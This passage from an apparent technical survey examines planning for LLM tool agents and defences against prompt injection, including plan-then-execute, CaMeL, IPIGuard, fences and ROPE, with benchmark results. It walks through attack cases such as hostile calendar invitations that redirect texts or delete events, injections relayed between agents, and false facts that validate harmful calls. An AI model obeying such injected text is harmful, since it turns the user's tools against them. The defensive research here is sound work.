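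Replanning is a more serious problem for prediction. A planner with a fixed tie-breaking rule always produces the same plan from the same state, so the variation comes from the tools' responses, which the observer can't know before the run. Shakey's program used a rule that limits this variation, because it only skips or repeats steps of an existing plan and so adds no new kinds of call. The developer can require approval for a completely new plan if it includes a tool that wasn't in the original.

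Banning replanning would make the agent easier to predict but somewhat less successful. In the ALFWorld tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 56% of tasks with a fixed plan and 63% when it could revise the plan after each step. Replanning harms auditability less than predictability, as long as the application stores each version of the plan and the state that led to each change.

### Purposes written after the fact

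A model can generate a plausible reason for almost any call. Its stated reason for calling `delete_event`, for example, might be that it was removing a duplicate. A causal link is harder to invent because a program derives it from the contracts, and the program finds none for this deletion, whatever reason the model generates.

A program can compute links for a run that had no plan by treating the logged calls as a plan. These links show what each call contributed, but not why the model made it. They can also make a mistaken call look purposeful, for example if a faulty contract for `create_event` makes the call appear to supply the identifier for `update_event`.

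Recording the links before the run provides stronger evidence, because neither the model nor the developer can then change the purposes to fit the outcome. If a program also blocks calls outside the plan, an auditor can tell from the recorded purpose why it allowed a call, even though the record doesn't explain the model's internal reasoning.

### What comes from working backward

Most of the predictability comes from having an explicit plan and enforcing it. That plan would limit the agent's calls in the same way whether a forward planner, a backward planner or a person wrote it.

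Auditability depends more on backward reasoning, because a call's purpose links it to something that comes later. A regression planner identifies these purposes as it searches, since it adds only calls that supply a fact in the current subgoal. A forward planner may include calls that serve no purpose, unless it finds a shortest plan. But a program can go backward through the finished plan, record the links and remove any call that has none, so the audit table doesn't require a backward search.

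To test whether backward planning makes tool sequences more predictable and auditable, an experiment could give forward and backward planners the same contracts, tie-breaking rules and enforcement. It would compare the tool sequences across repeated runs and count the calls with a confirmed purpose. If both planners returned the same plans, there would be no reason to expect a difference in these measures. A third group of agents, with the same plans in their prompts but no enforcement, would show how much of the benefit comes from enforcing the plans.

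## Prompt injection and plans fixed in advance

Anyone who can send the user a calendar invitation can get text to the phone assistant. An invitation's description might contain an instruction to delete another event, or to send the clinic's text to a different number. The assistant receives this description when `search_events` returns it. A *prompt injection* is text that reaches a model through a tool's output or another outside source and that the model wrongly obeys as an instruction.

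In the ordinary loop, the model chooses its next call from the whole conversation, so the text in the invitation can lead it away from what the user asked for. `delete_event` is in the catalogue and the search has returned an identifier, so only the model's judgment prevents the deletion. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, point out that this exposure recurs after every tool call.

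A planner that works only from the user's goal, the contracts and the facts known at the start never processes the invitation. No subgoal needs the effect of `delete_event`, so the invitation can't add that call to the plan. This protection assumes the attacker can't write the contracts, because a false add effect could make any tool relevant.

### What a fixed plan leaves open

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach the *plan-then-execute pattern*. The agent fixes its list of calls before it reads any untrusted data, and then makes only those calls. In the paper's example, a user wants today's schedule sent to a boss, so the agent plans to read the calendar and send one email to the boss's address. An injection in the calendar can't add a call, but it can change the body of the email in any way.

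The dentist plan has the same weakness. It contains `send_text`, which needs a phone number. If the language model supplies the number after reading the hostile invitation, it may use the attacker's number. The contract doesn't prevent this, because `phone_number` doesn't specify whose number it is. The model could also pass the wrong identifier to `update_event` and move a different appointment.

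| Injected instruction | Model chooses each call | Fixed calls | Fixed calls, with the number copied from the contact list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete another event | can succeed | fails | fails |
| Send the text to another number | can succeed | can succeed | fails |
| Change the wording of the text | can succeed | can succeed | can succeed |

The last column assumes that a program copies the number and that the model still writes the message after reading the invitation.

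### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), controls the data as well as the calls. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its parts:

- A planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no tool outputs. It writes a Python program that makes the calls.
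- A second, *quarantined* model processes untrusted text, for example to pick the dentist appointment out of a list of events. It can't call tools.
- An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a security policy before each call.

For the dentist task, a policy could allow `send_text` only with a number from the contact list. If the hostile invitation led the quarantined model to output any other number, the interpreter would refuse the call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes changing the recipient as a typical attack that these checks stop.

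The program may contain branches, such as a web search if the contact list has no entry for the clinic. Untrusted data can then influence which branch runs, but it can't add a new one.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, where a main agent delegates professional tasks to four specialized agents. Running CaMeL on every agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists, so the researchers had to add a full description of the output format to every tool.

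CaMeL reduced the average success rate of a separate set of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The benefit depended heavily on the model. The success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% on GPT-4.1, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable, because these attacks were fixed in advance and a determined attacker would adapt them. The researchers used no security policies, so the results show the effect of separating planning from untrusted text, not of checking arguments.

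The attacks that still succeeded exploited handovers between agents. In one demonstration, a main agent had a database agent fetch information about job applicants, then passed a summary to a notification agent. The summary included an injected instruction from the database. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request and planned an extra email to the attacker. Each agent followed its own plan, but the notification agent had based its plan on untrusted text. When Peters-Gill and colleagues passed such data separately from instructions, no attack succeeded, but task success on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points on average.

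### IPIGuard: a fixed graph with extra lookups

*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model draw up a graph of tool calls, with arrows showing which calls depend on which. The agent then follows the graph, filling in missing arguments from the responses to earlier calls. It may add calls that only read information, but not calls that change anything. In the dentist task, it could look up a second calendar entry but couldn't add a call to `delete_event`.

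IPIGuard also has a defence against attacks that use a tool already in the plan. While filling in an argument, the model may come across an injected instruction, such as a request to text another number. IPIGuard prompts the model to write that instruction as a separate new call. The program simulates this call instead of running it, and the model goes back to the planned one. The defence relies on the model's behaviour, so it is not guaranteed to work.

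With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection, IPIGuard completed 67.01% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 68.04% for an undefended agent. Across four kinds of attack, it lowered the average success rate from 13.16% to 0.69%. It used more than twice as many tokens. The researchers also removed parts of the system and tested it against the strongest of the four attacks:

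| Version | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 68.04% | 27.19% |
| Fixed graph only | 52.58% | 3.18% |
| Fixed graph with extra lookups | 64.95% | 4.77% |
| Fixed graph with pretended calls | 51.55% | 0.32% |
| Fixed graph with both | 69.07% | 0.64% |

Fixing the calls in advance stopped most attacks by itself, but it lowered task completion by about 15 points. Allowing extra lookups recovered nearly all of that loss. The full system's score differs by two points between the two tests, or about two of the 97 tasks, so small differences here mean little.

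A lookup can reveal information. If an injection makes an agent open a web address that contains the user's account number, the website's owner receives the number. An and colleagues, however, treat lookups as safe because they change nothing. They even suggest that some of the remaining "successful" attacks, such as visits to a website the attacker chose, have no real impact.

### Relative security

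Testing a defence against known attacks can't show that it stops every attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a definition that supports proofs about leaks of the user's data.

Dongol's definition measures what the injection adds by comparing the agent with a *reference agent* that runs the same plan under the same runtime checks, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. Requiring that nothing the attacker receives depend on private data would be too strict for a useful agent. If Alice tells her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker can get the calendar just by requesting a meeting.

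Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be two possible values of the private data. An agent leaks the pair if the attacker can send it the same content in both cases and observe different behaviour. The agent is *relatively secure* if, for every pair,

$$\text{the agent leaks } (\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \implies \text{the reference agent leaks } (\sigma_1, \sigma_2).$$

The attacker may send the two agents different content. An injection that extracts Alice's calendar therefore passes, because a genuine meeting request would get the same calendar from the reference agent. One that also extracts a password reset code fails, because no email makes the reference agent send the code. In the dentist task, sending the text to the attacker's number would reveal the appointment time to someone the reference agent never texts.

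The definition can count an injection as relatively secure even when it reveals an entire secret number. This happens if the reference agent confirms or denies one guess at the number, because for any two numbers, some guess distinguishes them. Dongol gives a stricter version that rejects this case.

A *fence* is a runtime check that withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. The main result is that every plan is relatively secure if the fence permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could cause the agent to call. The proof, which Dongol checked in Isabelle, assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the secrets don't affect when the model follows an injection.

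A fence can also prevent the agent from finishing its task. If the phone assistant loses `send_text` when it reads the calendar, it can't text the clinic afterward. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same fence. In some of the 20 valid orders, the agent avoids the problem by sending the text before it searches the calendar, but a developer may want the calendar change to come first. `update_event` also has to stay available, and if an injection could call it, the theorem wouldn't cover the rest of this plan.

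Asking the user for approval is less restrictive, but how well it protects against injection depends on how specific the approval is. If the user approves only "send a text", an injected call can use up that approval with a different number and message. Approving the exact number and wording limits an injected call to sending the same text.

Dongol also found a gap in source tracking like CaMeL's. A program might send "1" if the quarantined model gives one answer and "0" if it gives another. Both messages pass the policy because neither contains private data, but the choice between them can reveal private data. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent this, but Dongol leaves that mode to future work.

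The definition covers only leaks. Deleting one of the user's events reveals nothing to the attacker, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to run.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Sometimes nobody can know the right tool calls in advance. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that requests sales data from a billing service and learns that the service has moved. An agent that can't change its plan will keep making the same failed request. A coding agent can't decide which file to edit until it sees which test fails. A plan can include branches for a few foreseeable problems, but not for every possible error message.

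If the agent makes a new plan from what it has read, an attacker can influence that plan. Xiang and colleagues call this the "security paradox". It mostly doesn't show up in common tests, because only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built 60 tasks that all require replanning and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first. These are results with GPT-4o:

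| Defence | How it limits the agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limits | 53.33% | 37.80% |
| DRIFT | makes a plan first, then judges departures from it | 30.00% | 0.83% |
| Tool Filter | selects the tools at the start | 8.33% | 4.22% |
| Progent | updates tool permissions during the run | 6.67% | 1.69% |
| CaMeL | fixes a program at the start | 0.00% | 0.00% |

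CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to its fixed program. Missing policies may also have contributed, since *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of these tasks.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the sequence of calls open but restricts their arguments. Before the task starts, a language model reads the user's request and decides which sources may supply each sensitive argument. A program then checks every call that changes something. For the dentist task, it could accept phone numbers only from the user's contacts and allow a deletion only if the request named the event. On the AgentDyn tasks with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE lowered the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3% and completed 36.7% of tasks, compared with 46.7% for an undefended agent.

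Rewording an injection can't make this check accept a value that appears only in untrusted text. But the injection can still steer the agent toward a different value that the check accepts. If the check accepts any number in the contact list, an injection could get the assistant to send the clinic's text to the user's employer.

### Whether regression makes replanning safer

Goal regression also suggests keeping the user's goal and the contracts fixed, so that new responses can change only the recorded facts. Any call in the new plan must then supply something the original goal requires, so an instruction to delete an unrelated event still has no effect, however often the agent replans. This follows from the relevance test, but none of these studies tested it as a defence.

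The restriction fails when a harmful call serves the goal. Suppose the calendar rejects overlapping events, so `update_event` also requires `slot_free`, and the user already has a meeting at 4 PM. Deleting that meeting would free the slot, so the contract for `delete_event` now lists `slot_free` as an add effect. The tool becomes relevant, and the planner can return a valid plan that deletes a meeting the user wanted to keep. Xiang and colleagues give a similar case in which a coding agent has to reproduce a reported bug. Running a command included in the report appears to serve that goal because it supposedly fetches the necessary test files, but it actually runs the attacker's code.

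A developer could try to protect the meeting by making `meeting_cancelled` a precondition of `delete_event`. But regression relies on a true description of the current state, and the attacker can supply a false fact. If the hostile invitation states that the 4 PM meeting is off and the assistant records this as true, the plan to delete the meeting becomes valid again. The invitation doesn't have to contain an instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions could miss it.

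False values cause the same problem. In another of Xiang and colleagues' examples, a user wants to pay a friend back for flowers, and the agent looks up the price online and finds a hostile page that lists an inflated price. The payment serves the goal and goes to the right person, but the amount is wrong.

Regression can at least show which facts need protection, because it identifies the facts that each call depends on. In the calendar example, the developer could replace `meeting_cancelled` with `cancelled_by_organiser` and allow only a tool that verifies the sender's identity to add this fact. This would stop the false invitation, but the assistant would also ignore a genuine cancellation that a colleague had passed on.

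Xiang and colleagues propose that a language model could judge changes to a plan without seeing the untrusted text that prompted them. A planner could give that model a list of the new calls and the facts each one supplies. The model might then flag a deletion when the request was to move a meeting, but it couldn't tell from the list whether the meeting had been cancelled. The agent would have to ask the user.

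Regression offers no protection when the user lets outside text set the goal, for example by telling the assistant to do whatever the clinic's latest email says. The planner will then find calls that achieve the email's goal, whoever wrote the email. An and colleagues advise users not to make such requests. A less restrictive option is for the assistant to state the goal it finds in the email, such as moving the appointment to 4 PM, and get the user's approval before planning any calls.
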